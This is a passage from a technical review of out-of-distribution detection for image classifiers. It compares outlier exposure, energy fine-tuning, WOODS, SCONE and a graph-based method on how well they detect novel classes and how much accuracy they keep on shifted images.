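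Outlier exposure can lower accuracy under shift because it mainly reduces the logit of the class that the network wrongly predicts for an outlier. Suppose many outliers are pale, blurry photographs that the network at first classifies as cars. Training then makes paleness and blur lower the "car" logit in particular. A sunny car has neither feature, so it is still classified correctly and clean accuracy does not fall. A snowy car has both, and its logits might change to 2.5, 3 and 2, so the network classifies it as a "truck".

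Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that energy fine-tuning also makes outputs more uniform. For an outlier below the margin, the slope of the energy loss for each logit is

$$2\,(m_{\text{out}} - E(x))\,p_k(x),$$

so the largest logit falls fastest and moves closer to the others. This is correct, but it does not show that the logits end up equal. An outlier that starts with one logit of 10 and nine of 0 meets a margin of −7 once its top logit has fallen to about 7. Its top probability will have gone from 99.96% only to about 99%.

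Their measurement of entropy on shifted images is better evidence. Entropy is zero when a network puts all its probability on one class, and reaches its maximum, about 2.3 for ten classes, when all are equally likely. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on energy, using as outliers either a shrunken version of ImageNet or TIN-597, a set from OpenOOD v1.5. With the ImageNet outliers, average entropy on shifted images rose from 0.11 to 1.05, so the uncertainty had clearly spread to those images. With TIN-597, average entropy rose only to 0.14.

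Yet shifted accuracy also fell with TIN-597, from 87.4% to 83.7%. On CIFAR-100 it fell by six points, while entropy rose only from 0.92 to 1.15. A general rise in uncertainty therefore can't fully explain the loss. Some of it probably comes from changes that favour one wrong class over the right one, as in the truck example.

### The cost in accuracy

Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on three sets of known classes. For the CIFAR datasets, they fine-tuned a large network for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged five runs. For ImageNet-200, which consists of 200 ImageNet classes, they used the other 800 classes as outliers and averaged three runs. The shifted images were test images with added Gaussian noise. This table gives shifted accuracy:

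| Known classes | Outliers | Before fine-tuning | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 87.35% | 72.57% | 79.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 87.35% | 80.51% | 83.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 55.95% | 45.48% | 48.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 55.95% | 46.25% | 50.00% |
| ImageNet-200 | Other 800 classes | 74.84% | 74.75% | 73.31% |

The next table gives FPR95 for the same networks. Outlier exposure uses maximum softmax probability as its detection score, and energy fine-tuning uses energy, so each needs its own baseline.

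| Known classes | Outliers | Top probability, before | Outlier exposure | Energy, before | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 41.96% | 6.63% | 32.45% | 3.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 41.96% | 11.60% | 32.45% | 19.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 74.63% | 22.29% | 67.42% | 13.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 74.63% | 26.88% | 67.42% | 26.87% |
| ImageNet-200 | Other 800 classes | 58.23% | 53.62% | 51.94% | 59.73% |

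On both CIFAR datasets, detection improved a great deal, but accuracy on shifted inputs fell by 4 to 15 points. The largest loss came from outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet outliers, where clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. The standard deviation between runs in that case was about four points, much smaller than the 15-point loss.

That case may exaggerate the usual loss of accuracy. The researchers describe their ImageNet dataset, with its images shrunk, as containing all 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 images. ImageNet has many dogs, cats, birds and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. Unless the researchers removed these images, they were training the network to be unsure about objects it was supposed to recognise.

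The loss of shifted accuracy also varies among methods with similar detection. Prior networks, a Bayesian method that also trains on outliers, had an FPR95 of 4.3% with the ImageNet outliers and lost less than two points of shifted accuracy. With TIN-597, the same method had an FPR95 of 17.3% and lost eight points. A method can detect new classes well without losing ten points of shifted accuracy, but its loss may be larger with a different outlier set.

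On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure hardly changed shifted accuracy, and energy fine-tuning lowered it by 1.5 points. This isn't good evidence that outlier training is safe for larger images, because it barely helped detection. Outlier exposure lowered FPR95 by less than five points, and energy fine-tuning worsened it by almost eight. Accuracy may have fallen so little because the outliers came from the same collection as the known images. They differed in class but not much in style, so training on them was unlikely to make the network associate an unusual appearance with uncertainty.

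Li and colleagues also found a substantial drop in accuracy, using a different training procedure and other kinds of shift. They trained one small CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outlier exposure from the start, using TIN-597 and a weight of 0.5, and averaged three runs of each. The shifted images came from STL-10 and CINIC-10, which contain ordinary photographs of the same classes, and from CIFAR-10-C, which contains test images with 15 kinds of corruption. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% across these datasets, so the drop is not limited to artificial noise.

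Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the novel datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used in training. It also noticeably reduced clean accuracy, which fine-tuning had not done in the other experiments. The classifier may therefore have lost some accuracy on shifted images because it was worse in general, not because it was particularly weak under shift. Training with outliers from the start may do more harm than briefly fine-tuning a trained network with them, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

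### How the choice of outliers changes the damage

If uncertainty spreads through shared features, training on different outliers should lower accuracy on different kinds of shifted image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, and the results fit this prediction. The table gives error rates for five of the corruptions and the average over all 15.

| Corruption | Before fine-tuning | Outlier exposure, ImageNet | Outlier exposure, TIN-597 | Energy, ImageNet | Energy, TIN-597 |
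|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 42.4% | 82.0% | 52.0% | 73.9% | 47.3% |
| Impulse noise | 44.1% | 70.9% | 56.5% | 73.0% | 52.9% |
| JPEG compression | 18.6% | 21.4% | 41.3% | 22.7% | 51.3% |
| Snow | 14.4% | 22.4% | 18.6% | 21.0% | 17.7% |
| Contrast | 18.2% | 17.0% | 16.4% | 15.1% | 19.8% |
| Average of all 15 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 30.0% | 31.7% | 29.6% |

The averages for the two outlier sets are within about two points of each other, but the sets differ in how much they raise the error on particular corruptions. With ImageNet outliers, outlier exposure nearly doubled the error on glass blur, which makes an image look as if it were behind frosted glass, and had little effect on JPEG compression. With TIN-597, it more than doubled the error on JPEG compression and raised the error on glass blur much less. The same pattern appears with energy fine-tuning and on CIFAR-100, where energy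 fine-tuning raised the error on JPEG compression from 44.9% to 73.3% with TIN-597 but only to 49.3% with ImageNet.

The two outlier sets may contain different artefacts from resizing and compression. If the TIN-597 images have more compression artefacts than CIFAR-10, a network could learn to associate those artefacts with outliers. The researchers did not test this. Whatever the cause, the damage depends heavily on the combination of outliers and shift, so a test with a single kind of noise can give a very misleading estimate. With ImageNet outliers, glass blur and the three kinds of noise accounted for about 70% of the total increase in error from outlier exposure, while error on low-contrast images fell slightly.

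The benefit for detection also depends on how closely the training outliers resemble the novel images. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* measured each novel dataset's distance from the training outliers and found that detection got worse as this distance grew. With 300,000 random images as outliers, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 from 93.4% to 98.6%. In this test, the outliers closest to the novel images were very similar to them.

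On ImageNet, the researchers found no outliers that worked as well. They tried photographs of places and YFCC15M, a large collection of varied photographs, and used the largest logit as the score.

| Training | AUROC, easier new classes | AUROC, harder new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3% | 75.1% |
| Outlier exposure, places | 82.4% | 75.6% |
| Outlier exposure, YFCC15M | 79.4% | 72.6% |

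Outliers are therefore difficult to choose. They should resemble the new objects that will appear in deployment but not known objects in bad conditions, and engineers usually can't predict either. A broader collection is more likely to include something like the deer, but also something that looks like a car in snow.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also tested POEM, which selects outliers near the boundary with the known classes. Training on these outliers might make a model less certain about shifted images than easier ones would. On CIFAR-100, POEM had the lowest shifted accuracy of any method with ImageNet outliers, at 42.2%, but with TIN-597 it reached 52.5%, better than both outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning. POEM also trains from scratch, so these results can't isolate the effect of selecting difficult outliers.

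### A smaller penalty can avoid much of the loss

The weight on the outlier term also matters. In the energy sweep described earlier, the smallest weight improved detection without visibly lowering accuracy on shifted inputs, and only larger weights produced a clear trade-off.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran the same kind of sweep for outlier exposure:

| Weight on outliers | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
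|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 35.2% |
| 0.0005 | 86.4% | 8.4% |
| 0.005 | 84.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.05 | 82.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 81.5% | 5.6% |

Even the smallest weight, 0.0005, lowered accuracy by four points, but it also lowered FPR95 by almost 27 points. Raising the weight to the usual 0.5 lowered accuracy by another five points and FPR95 by less than three more. An engineer who can tolerate an FPR95 of 8% would do much better with 0.0005 than with 0.5. The sweep did not include any weights between 0 and 0.0005, so outlier exposure might also have a range of weights that improve detection without lowering accuracy.

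It is less clear which of the two losses is safer. In the main comparison on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet outliers, energy fine-tuning beat outlier exposure on both shifted accuracy and FPR95. In the sweeps, with the same weights, outlier exposure did better on both, with 81.5% accuracy and 5.6% FPR95 against 75.6% and 6.1% for energy fine-tuning. The paper describes the settings as the same, but even the networks trained without outliers differ by about three points in shifted accuracy between the two experiments. The sweeps are therefore useful for comparing weights, but not for ranking the losses.

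Choosing a small weight requires measuring accuracy on shifted images, since the CIFAR-10 results show that clean accuracy does not reveal the drop under shift. Engineers without real shifted images could corrupt some of their held-out images and measure accuracy on those. They would need to use several kinds of corruption, because a network that classifies blurred images well may fail on compressed ones.

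### The "sensitive-robust" theorem

Zhang, Feng and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem they call the sensitive-robust dilemma. It gives a lower bound on a classifier's cross-entropy on shifted inputs. The bound rises as the classifier becomes more uncertain about novel inputs, if shifted and novel inputs are hard to treat differently.

The theorem needs a measure of how differently networks can treat two kinds of input. First, the total variation distance (TV) between two sets of class probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they put all their probability on different classes. The disparity between two networks $f$ and $f'$ on a distribution $P$, written $\text{disp}_P(f, f')$, is the average TV between their outputs on inputs from $P$. For a family $\mathcal{F}$ of networks, such as all the networks with a particular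 architecture, the disparity discrepancy is then

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(P, Q) = \sup_{f, f' \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\text{disp}_P(f, f') - \text{disp}_Q(f, f')\big).$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of shifted inputs and $Q$ that of novel inputs. If the discrepancy is small, any two networks in the family that agree on the deer must also roughly agree on the snowy car, whereas if it is large, some such pair can disagree on the car.

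Write $\ell(x)$ for the outlier-exposure loss on one input, without its weight. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{shifted}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;\geq\; C - \mathbb{E}_{\text{novel}}\Big[\sqrt{2\,(\ell(x) - \log K)}\Big] - 2\,d_{\mathcal{F}}(P, Q),$$

where $C$ does not depend on the particular network. Better training for detection brings $\ell(x)$ closer to its minimum of $\log K$, which shrinks the square root and raises the bound.

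The proof begins with the novel inputs. The difference $\ell(x) - \log K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the network's output to the uniform distribution $U$, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on total variation:

$$\text{TV}(p(x), U) \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\ell(x) - \log K)}.$$

A network with a low outlier loss must therefore give nearly uniform outputs on novel inputs. The next step carries this over to shifted inputs. Let $f^*$ be the network in the family whose outputs are closest to uniform on both kinds of input together, and let $\delta$ be the sum of its average distances from uniform on the two. The triangle inequality and the definition of the discrepancy give

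$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{shifted}}[\text{TV}(p(x), U)] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\text{novel}}[\text{TV}(p(x), U)] + d_{\mathcal{F}}(P, Q) + \delta.$$

The last step of the proof uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which implies that cross-entropy is at least 2d − 1, where d is the total variation distance between the true label and the output. A nearly uniform output is far from a definite label, so its cross-entropy can't be very low.

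The theorem does not directly cover energy fine-tuning, because the energy loss does not require uniform outputs. The argument for energy fine-tuning is instead that the largest logit falls fastest, but this does not establish how uniform the outputs become.

#### How much the bound can show

The theorem limits cross-entropy, not accuracy. Suppose a ten-class network assigns every shifted image a probability of 11% for the right class and about 9.9% for each wrong one. Its cross-entropy is 2.2, almost as bad as a uniform guess, but it labels every image correctly. The theorem therefore can't prove that accuracy on shifted images must fall.

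The bound is also weak as a statement about cross-entropy. The paper does not put numbers into it, but the calculation is simple for ten classes with one correct label per image. The distance between such a label and the uniform distribution is 0.9. The joint-error constant $\delta$ is zero for an ordinary network, since setting all the weights and biases in the final layer to zero gives a uniform output on every input. This leaves

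$$C = 2 \times 0.9 - 1 = 0.8.$$

Even if outputs on novel inputs are uniform and there is no discrepancy, the theorem guarantees only that the cross-entropy on shifted inputs is at least 0.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The outputs on shifted inputs would then also be uniform, and the true cross-entropy would be 2.3. A network with a cross-entropy of 0.8 could still classify every input correctly, by giving each correct label a probability of 45%. Having more classes barely raises the bound. With 100 classes it is at most 0.98, while a uniform guess has a cross-entropy of 4.6.

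Cross-entropy is never negative, so the theorem gives no useful bound once the right-hand side falls below zero. With ten classes, this happens when the discrepancy exceeds 0.4. It also happens with no discrepancy if the network gives one class a probability of about 47% or more on every novel input and splits the rest evenly among the other nine.

A discrepancy of 0.4 is easy to reach. Suppose one network answers "car" with near certainty on every input, and another answers "truck" when an input looks like a shifted known object and "car" otherwise. If the second network answers "truck" on 70% of the shifted inputs and mistakenly on 30% of the novel ones, the two networks' disparity is 0.7 on shifted inputs and 0.3 on novel ones, so the discrepancy is at least 0.4. Any better separation makes the theorem vacuous. A system that accepts most snowy cars and rejects most deer has to separate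 them at least this well, so the theorem can't rule it out.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that some novel inputs will closely resemble known or shifted ones, because novel inputs can be anything outside the known classes. This is their reply to the possible objection that the two groups may differ greatly. They consider detecting the similar inputs the central difficulty of the task, and they give examples of very similar pairs from widely used benchmarks.

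The reply is right about the hardest novel inputs, but the discrepancy is an average over all of them. If a share $s$ of novel inputs is indistinguishable from shifted ones and a network can perfectly separate the rest, the discrepancy is $1 - s$. With ten classes, the theorem is therefore informative only if $s$ is above 60%.

Their CIFAR experiments are probably far from that case. The novel images include house numbers, textures and scenes, while the shifted ones are noisy photographs of animals and vehicles. A network could surely be trained to separate these two groups, so the discrepancy would be large and the theorem could not explain the measured losses. Neither outlier exposure nor energy fine-tuning trains for that separation, because both train the network on clean images and outliers but never on shifted images that it should still recognise. The researchers' own remedy, decoupled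 uncertainty learning, doesn't add such images either. It is meant to keep training on outliers from making the class probabilities less certain.

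## Learning from unlabelled deployment data with an energy margin

Training on auxiliary outliers can harm accuracy on snowy cars partly because the training set contains no snowy cars. A deployed vehicle, however, films snowy cars and deer all the time, though without labels. Bai and colleagues train on such footage, which they call wild data. Their method, SCONE, is designed to improve both accuracy on shifted inputs and detection of new classes at the same time.

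### What wild data contain

Bai and colleagues model wild data as a mixture of clean, shifted and novel-class inputs:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1 - \pi_c - \pi_s)\,P_{\text{clean}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{shifted}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{novel}}.$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of shifted inputs and $\pi_s$ is the share of novel-class inputs. The usual setting is $\pi_c = 0.5$ and $\pi_s = 0.1$. A thousand images from the vehicle would then include 400 sunny cars, 500 snowy cars and 100 deer, all unlabelled. The engineers still have their labelled sunny photographs.

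Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of training on wild data in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, because auxiliary outliers are hard to choose in advance. Their mixture had only clean and novel inputs. Wild data are very easy to collect and match the inputs the system will receive, but most of the images may belong to known classes, so a network can't just learn to reject them all.

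### WOODS rejects as much wild data as it can

The method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, WOODS, trains the classifier and the detector together on a constrained problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \Pr_{x\,\sim\,\text{wild}}[\text{accept } x] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{x\,\sim\,\text{clean}}[\text{reject } x] \leq \alpha, \quad \Pr_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{clean}}[\hat{y}(x) \neq y] \leq \tau.$$

The network should reject as many wild images as possible, but it may reject at most a share $\alpha$ of the labelled clean images and mislabel at most a share $\tau$ of them.

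It may seem odd to reward rejecting wild images when most of them show known objects. But suppose the mixture is 90% clean and 10% novel, and $\alpha$ is 5%. If $A$ stands for the share of each group that the detector accepts, then

$$A_{\text{wild}} = 0.9\,A_{\text{clean}} + 0.1\,A_{\text{novel}}.$$

The first constraint keeps $A_{\text{clean}}$ at 95% or more, so $A_{\text{wild}}$ can't fall below 85.5%. The detector can reach that minimum only by rejecting every novel image, so it learns to identify the deer images without labels for them.

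In the version that Bai and colleagues build on, the detector accepts an image if its energy is zero or less. The number of accepted images has no useful gradient for training, so the method replaces it with a smooth sigmoid function. The augmented Lagrangian method then turns the constraints into penalties that grow while the network violates the constraints. For a two-class version, Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the best possible detector as the amount of data grows, if the family of networks is not too flexible. Their bound on the remaining gap is proportional to one over the share of novel images, so it is ten times as large when 1% of the wild images are novel as when 10% are.

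On CIFAR-100, WOODS had an average FPR95 about seven points lower than outlier exposure. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) describes the standard test for methods that train on wild data. To test detection of house numbers, researchers mix house numbers into the wild data, so the network has already trained on unlabelled examples of the kind of novel image it must later detect.

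### Why WOODS rejects snowy cars

When the wild data also contain shifted images, the quantity that WOODS minimises becomes

$$A_{\text{wild}} = 0.4\,A_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,A_{\text{shifted}} + 0.1\,A_{\text{novel}}$$

for the usual mixture. The constraints protect only clean images. Rejecting every snowy car lowers the total by up to 0.5, while rejecting every deer lowers it by at most 0.1. WOODS therefore has up to five times as much to gain from rejecting the snowy cars.

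A model can reject an image of a snowy car and still label it "car". An energy above zero requires every logit to be negative, but the "car" logit can still be the largest. However, training to raise the energy lowers the largest logit fastest, as it does in energy fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues argue that this makes the outputs on shifted images nearly uniform and causes mistakes.

WOODS and SCONE were tested with different shares of shifted images in the wild data. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, the shift was Gaussian noise, and the novel inputs were images of house numbers, which always made up a tenth of the wild data.

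| Share of wild data that is shifted | WOODS, shifted accuracy | WOODS, FPR95 | SCONE, shifted accuracy | SCONE, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.4% | 1.2% | 76.5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 73.7% | 1.5% | 78.3% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 65.6% | 2.2% | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 52.8% | 2.1% | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 52.8% | 1.8% | 86.2% | 13.7% |

WOODS got worse at classifying noisy images as their share of the wild data rose to half, whereas SCONE learned from the same images and improved. The reward for rejecting noisy images is a better explanation for WOODS's decline than Bai and colleagues' suggestion that a larger share makes the shift more severe. The share changes only how many noisy images the network trains on, not how noisy each one is.

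The harm from WOODS depends on the novel inputs and the corruption. When the novel inputs were texture photographs instead of house numbers, its accuracy on shifted inputs was 83.1%, compared with 75.05% for ordinary training. WOODS did almost no harm under mild corruptions such as defocus blur.

### SCONE adds a margin

SCONE changes the constraint on clean images. WOODS requires most of them to have energies below zero, while SCONE requires most of them to have energies below a negative margin $\eta$:

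$$\Pr_{x\,\sim\,\text{clean}}[E(x) \geq \eta] \leq \alpha.$$

The boundary for wild images stays at zero. If $\eta = -10$, most sunny cars must have energies below −10, more than ten units below the boundary. A snowy car can then have a noticeably higher energy than a sunny one and still fall on the accepted side.

SCONE still rewards the network for rejecting snowy cars, since the wild objective has not changed. Bai and colleagues expect the margin to outweigh this incentive because it is a hard constraint, and because snowy cars have features close to those of sunny cars, so lowering the energies of sunny cars should also lower those of snowy cars.

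The shape of the sigmoid probably helps. An image with energy $E$ adds $1/(1 + e^{wE})$ to the wild objective, where $w$ is a learned parameter. With $w = 1$, the slope of this term is about 0.1 in magnitude at an energy of −2 but only 0.00005 at −10. Once the energy of a snowy car image has fallen to −10 along with that of the sunny ones, the objective hardly pushes it back up.

### A proof for two classes

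Bai and colleagues prove that a large enough margin guarantees correct labels on shifted inputs in a simplified case with two classes, say "car" and "truck". The classifier learns a single function $h(x)$ and uses $h/2$ as the logit for "car" and $-h/2$ as the logit for "truck". A positive $h$ therefore means "car", and the energy is

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{h(x)/2} + e^{-h(x)/2}\right).$$

The proof makes three assumptions:

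- The classifier labels every clean input correctly and gives it an energy below $\eta$.
- Every shifted input lies within a distance $\delta$ of some clean input of the same class, measured between their features.
- The function $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, which mathematicians call being $L$-Lipschitz.

First, low energy forces clean inputs away from the boundary between the classes. The larger of the two exponentials is $e^{|h|/2}$, so their sum is at most twice that, and

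$$E(x) \geq -\tfrac{1}{2}|h(x)| - \log 2.$$

If the energy is below $\eta$, then $|h(x)| > -2\eta - 2\log 2$. Now take a snowy car $x_c$ and the nearby sunny car $x$. The classifier labels the sunny car correctly, so $h(x)$ is positive and exceeds that bound. Moving to the snowy car can lower $h$ by at most $L\delta$, which gives

$$h(x_c) > -2\eta - 2\log 2 - L\delta.$$

The right-hand side is positive, and the snowy car gets the right label, whenever

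$$\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta.$$

The argument for trucks is the same with the signs reversed.

Suppose $L = 1$, the distance $\delta$ is 2 and the margin is −2. The condition requires a margin below −0.69 − 1 = −1.69, so −2 is enough. Every sunny car has $h > 4 - 1.39 = 2.61$. The snowy car's $h$ can be at most 2 lower, so it is above 0.61 and the classifier labels it a car. With a margin of −1, the same steps guarantee only $h > -1.39$ for the snowy car, so the classifier could mislabel it.

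Under the proposition, the detector also accepts the shifted inputs, but in this set-up it accepts every input. For any number $u$, the sum $e^u + e^{-u}$ is at least 2, so the energy never exceeds −log 2 (about −0.69). The boundary is at zero, so the detector accepts the sunny car, the snowy car and the deer alike, whatever the network has learned. The result therefore supports the claim about accuracy but isn't evidence about detecting new classes. A real network with ten separate logits can make them all negative and reject an image, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

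The guarantee also depends on $L$ staying fixed. A network could lower the energies of clean images by multiplying $h$ by five, but this would also make $L$ five times larger and leave the predicted labels unchanged. A margin improves accuracy only if something, such as a penalty on large weights, keeps the network from meeting the margin by scaling $h$.

### What different margins do

The experiments are better evidence than the proof. This table gives results for different margins on the usual mixture of CIFAR-10 images, noisy CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers. The last column is the share of examples in a separate wild set that have energies above zero.

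| Margin | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 | Wild images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (WOODS) | 52.76% | 2.11% | 58.5% |
| −1 | 55.55% | 2.56% | 57.5% |
| −2 | 58.47% | 3.19% | 55.5% |
| −10 | 84.69% | 10.86% | 17.3% |
| −20 | 84.57% | 19.04% | 16.2% |
| −50 | 84.56% | 19.24% | 16.2% |

Compared with no margin, a margin of −10 raised accuracy on shifted inputs by 32 points but worsened FPR95 by about nine points. Lowering the margin to −20 worsened FPR95 by another eight points without improving accuracy. Some house-number images may move to low energies along with the clean images, where the wild objective no longer raises their energy. Clean accuracy stayed close to 95% throughout.

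Bai and colleagues acknowledge a possible trade-off, but they tested no margins between −2 and −10, where nearly all the change happens. A margin of −5 might give most of the accuracy with a smaller loss in detection, or the network might switch abruptly from one behaviour to the other.

As the last column shows, the detector rejected 58.5% of the wild images without a margin. Novel images make up 10% of the mixture, and rejecting 5% of the clean images would add only 2 percentage points. If the detector rejected no more than 5% of the clean images, it must have rejected more than 90% of the shifted ones. With a margin of −10, it rejected at most 15% of the shifted images, assuming it caught every house number.

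These figures apply to the boundary at zero, but FPR95 uses the 95% threshold. With the margin, clean images have energies around −16, so this threshold is probably far below zero and rejects more shifted images. Bai and colleagues don't report how many, so the share of noisy images for which SCONE gives a useful answer could be well below 84.69%.

The same column is how they choose the margin in practice. Engineers without labelled examples of either shift can try several margins and pick the one at which the share of rejected wild images drops sharply. This finds the point where the detector starts accepting shifted images, but it can't tell whether accepting them is worth the cost. The results for different corruptions, again with house numbers as the novel inputs, include some poor bargains:

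| Corruption | WOODS, shifted accuracy | SCONE, shifted accuracy | WOODS, FPR95 | SCONE, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted glass blur | 38.2% | 69.3% | 1.6% | 12.8% |
| Zoom blur | 69.2% | 90.9% | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| Snow | 88.1% | 90.9% | 2.4% | 13.2% |
| Defocus blur | 94.8% | 94.9% | 0.9% | 11.2% |
| Average of all 19 | 81.7% | 90.3% | 1.6% | 7.6% |

For frosted glass blur, the margin raised accuracy by 31 points and FPR95 by 11 points, but for defocus blur it raised accuracy by only 0.1 points and FPR95 by 10 points.

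### Comparison with ordinary training

WOODS is a weak baseline for accuracy on shifted inputs because it can do much worse than ordinary training. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on these inputs is 75.05% throughout. The next table compares this network's FPR95, using energy as the score, with results for WOODS and SCONE. LSUN-C and LSUN-R contain cropped and resized photographs, respectively, from a large collection of scenes, and Places365 is another collection of scenes.

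| Novel inputs | Ordinary, FPR95 | WOODS, shifted accuracy | WOODS, FPR95 | SCONE, shifted accuracy | SCONE, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 35.6% | 52.8% | 2.1% | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| LSUN-C | 8.3% | 76.9% | 1.8% | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| LSUN-R | 27.6% | 78.8% | 0.6% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| Places365 | 40.1% | 54.6% | 30.5% | 85.2% | 37.6% |
| Textures | 52.8% | 83.1% | 39.1% | 85.6% | 37.2% |

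With house numbers, SCONE beats ordinary training, mixup, IRM and VREx on both measures. With LSUN-C, it is much more accurate than ordinary training, but its FPR95 is two points worse. With Mahalanobis distance as the post-hoc score instead, the ordinary network wrongly accepts only 15.0% of the textures, compared with 37.2% for SCONE, but it is ten points less accurate than SCONE on noisy images.

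Bai and colleagues also report very low shifted accuracy for outlier exposure (37.6%) and energy fine-tuning (20.7%) with house numbers. Both methods treated the wild mixture as a set of outliers, which trained the network to be unsure about clean and noisy images of known classes, so these figures are not fair estimates of the methods' usual performance.

On ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, the known images again had added noise and the novel ones were plants from iNaturalist. WOODS had a shifted accuracy of 44.46% and an FPR95 of 10.50%, while SCONE had 65.34% and 27.13%. The margin raised accuracy by about 21 points, but it also raised the share of novel images accepted as known by about 17 points. The comparison doesn't include ordinary training, so it's unclear whether SCONE improves on it at this scale.

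The gain was also small when the shift was in artistic style. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, SCONE averaged 86.4% accuracy on unfamiliar styles, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training. On sketches alone, SCONE's accuracy was about two percentage points lower than ordinary training's.

### How far the results carry over

In the main experiments, the wild data contain the same type of noise and the same novel dataset as the test. A network trained on unlabelled noisy animals and house numbers must later classify noisy animals and reject house numbers. This is realistic if next winter looks like last winter and the new objects are always deer. It doesn't test what happens when the vehicle first meets fog or a moose. Katz-Samuels and colleagues distinguish a stationary setting, where the novel inputs in the wild data and the test come from the same distribution,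 from a non-stationary one. SCONE's main results are all for the stationary setting. (Zhang, Feng and colleagues retested SCONE with auxiliary outliers, and the next section covers their results.)

The SCONE paper also describes the mixture inconsistently. In the text, half the images are shifted and a tenth are novel, but the caption of the main table reverses these shares. The text is probably right, because in the experiment that varied the share of shifted images, SCONE reached the main table's 84.69% when that share was half, but only 78.27% when it was a tenth.

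### A graph-based analysis and method

In *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, Wang and Li (2024) treat labelled and wild images as points in a graph. Two images are strongly linked if random alterations, such as cropping and blurring, are likely to produce both from one original. Labelled images of the same class get an extra link. The leading eigenvectors of the matrix of link strengths give each image its features, so strongly linked images have similar features. Wang and Li prove that a network can learn the same features from a contrastive loss, which pulls linked images together and pushes others apart.

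Their main example has two known classes, angels and tigers, which appear as sketches in the labelled data and as paintings in the wild data. Pandas are the novel class. Let $a$ be the strength of the connection between images of the same class in different styles, and $b$ the strength between images of different classes in the same style. With three features per image and one particular weighting of the two kinds of link, a classifier trained on the sketches labels all the paintings correctly if

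$$\tfrac{9}{8}\,a > b.$$

Without the extra links from labels, the condition would be $a > b$, so the labels help slightly. If $b$ is too large, the features sort images by style instead of class. The two paintings then get identical features, and so do the two sketches, so the network can't classify clean images either. This case is therefore a poor model of the usual problem, where a network is accurate on clean images but not on shifted ones.

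The pandas get a feature of their own in both cases because they have only weak links to everything else, so the analysis leaves out the hardest part of detection, new objects that look like known ones. Wang and Li also consider pandas in the same style as the paintings. The paintings are then classified correctly whenever $a$ and $b$ are both positive, which suggests that footage of deer in the snow could help a network recognise snowy cars. Detection can get better or worse, depending on the strength of the links.

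They followed SCONE's experimental set-up. They trained a network with the contrastive loss for 1,000 epochs, fine-tuned it on labelled images for 20 epochs, and used nearest-neighbour distance as the detection score.

| Novel inputs | Method | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | SCONE | 94.7% | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| House numbers | Wang and Li | 93.1% | 86.6% | 0.1% |
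| LSUN-C | SCONE | 93.7% | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| LSUN-C | Wang and Li | 92.6% | 85.9% | 1.8% |
| Textures | SCONE | 94.0% | 85.6% | 37.2% |
| Textures | Wang and Li | 92.5% | 81.4% | 12.1% |

The graph-based method detected novel images much better than SCONE on all three datasets. It was slightly more accurate on shifted images with two of the datasets but four points less accurate with textures, and it always lost more than a point of clean accuracy. Some of the gain in detection may come from using a different score, since SCONE used energy.

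Wang and Li also include SharpDRO, a method for improving generalisation that uses no wild data. Its accuracy on shifted inputs was 79.0%, four points above ordinary training, and its FPR95 was lower than ordinary training's on all three novel datasets. On LSUN-C, its FPR95 of 5.7% was also lower than SCONE's. SharpDRO therefore improved both abilities without wild data, although SCONE's shifted accuracy was higher.

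### Asking people to label a few wild images

Wild data has no labels to show which unfamiliar images contain familiar objects, but people can provide them. In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2024) ask people to label a small number of wild images, either with a known class or as novel. The classifier then trains on the clean images and the labelled shifted ones, and the detector learns to separate the clean images from the labelled novel ones.

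To choose the images, they calculate how training on each one, with the network's own prediction as the label, would change the network's weights. They subtract the average change for clean training images and measure what remains along the direction in which the wild images vary most. Images with large values differ most from the clean ones. The table gives results with textures as the novel inputs.

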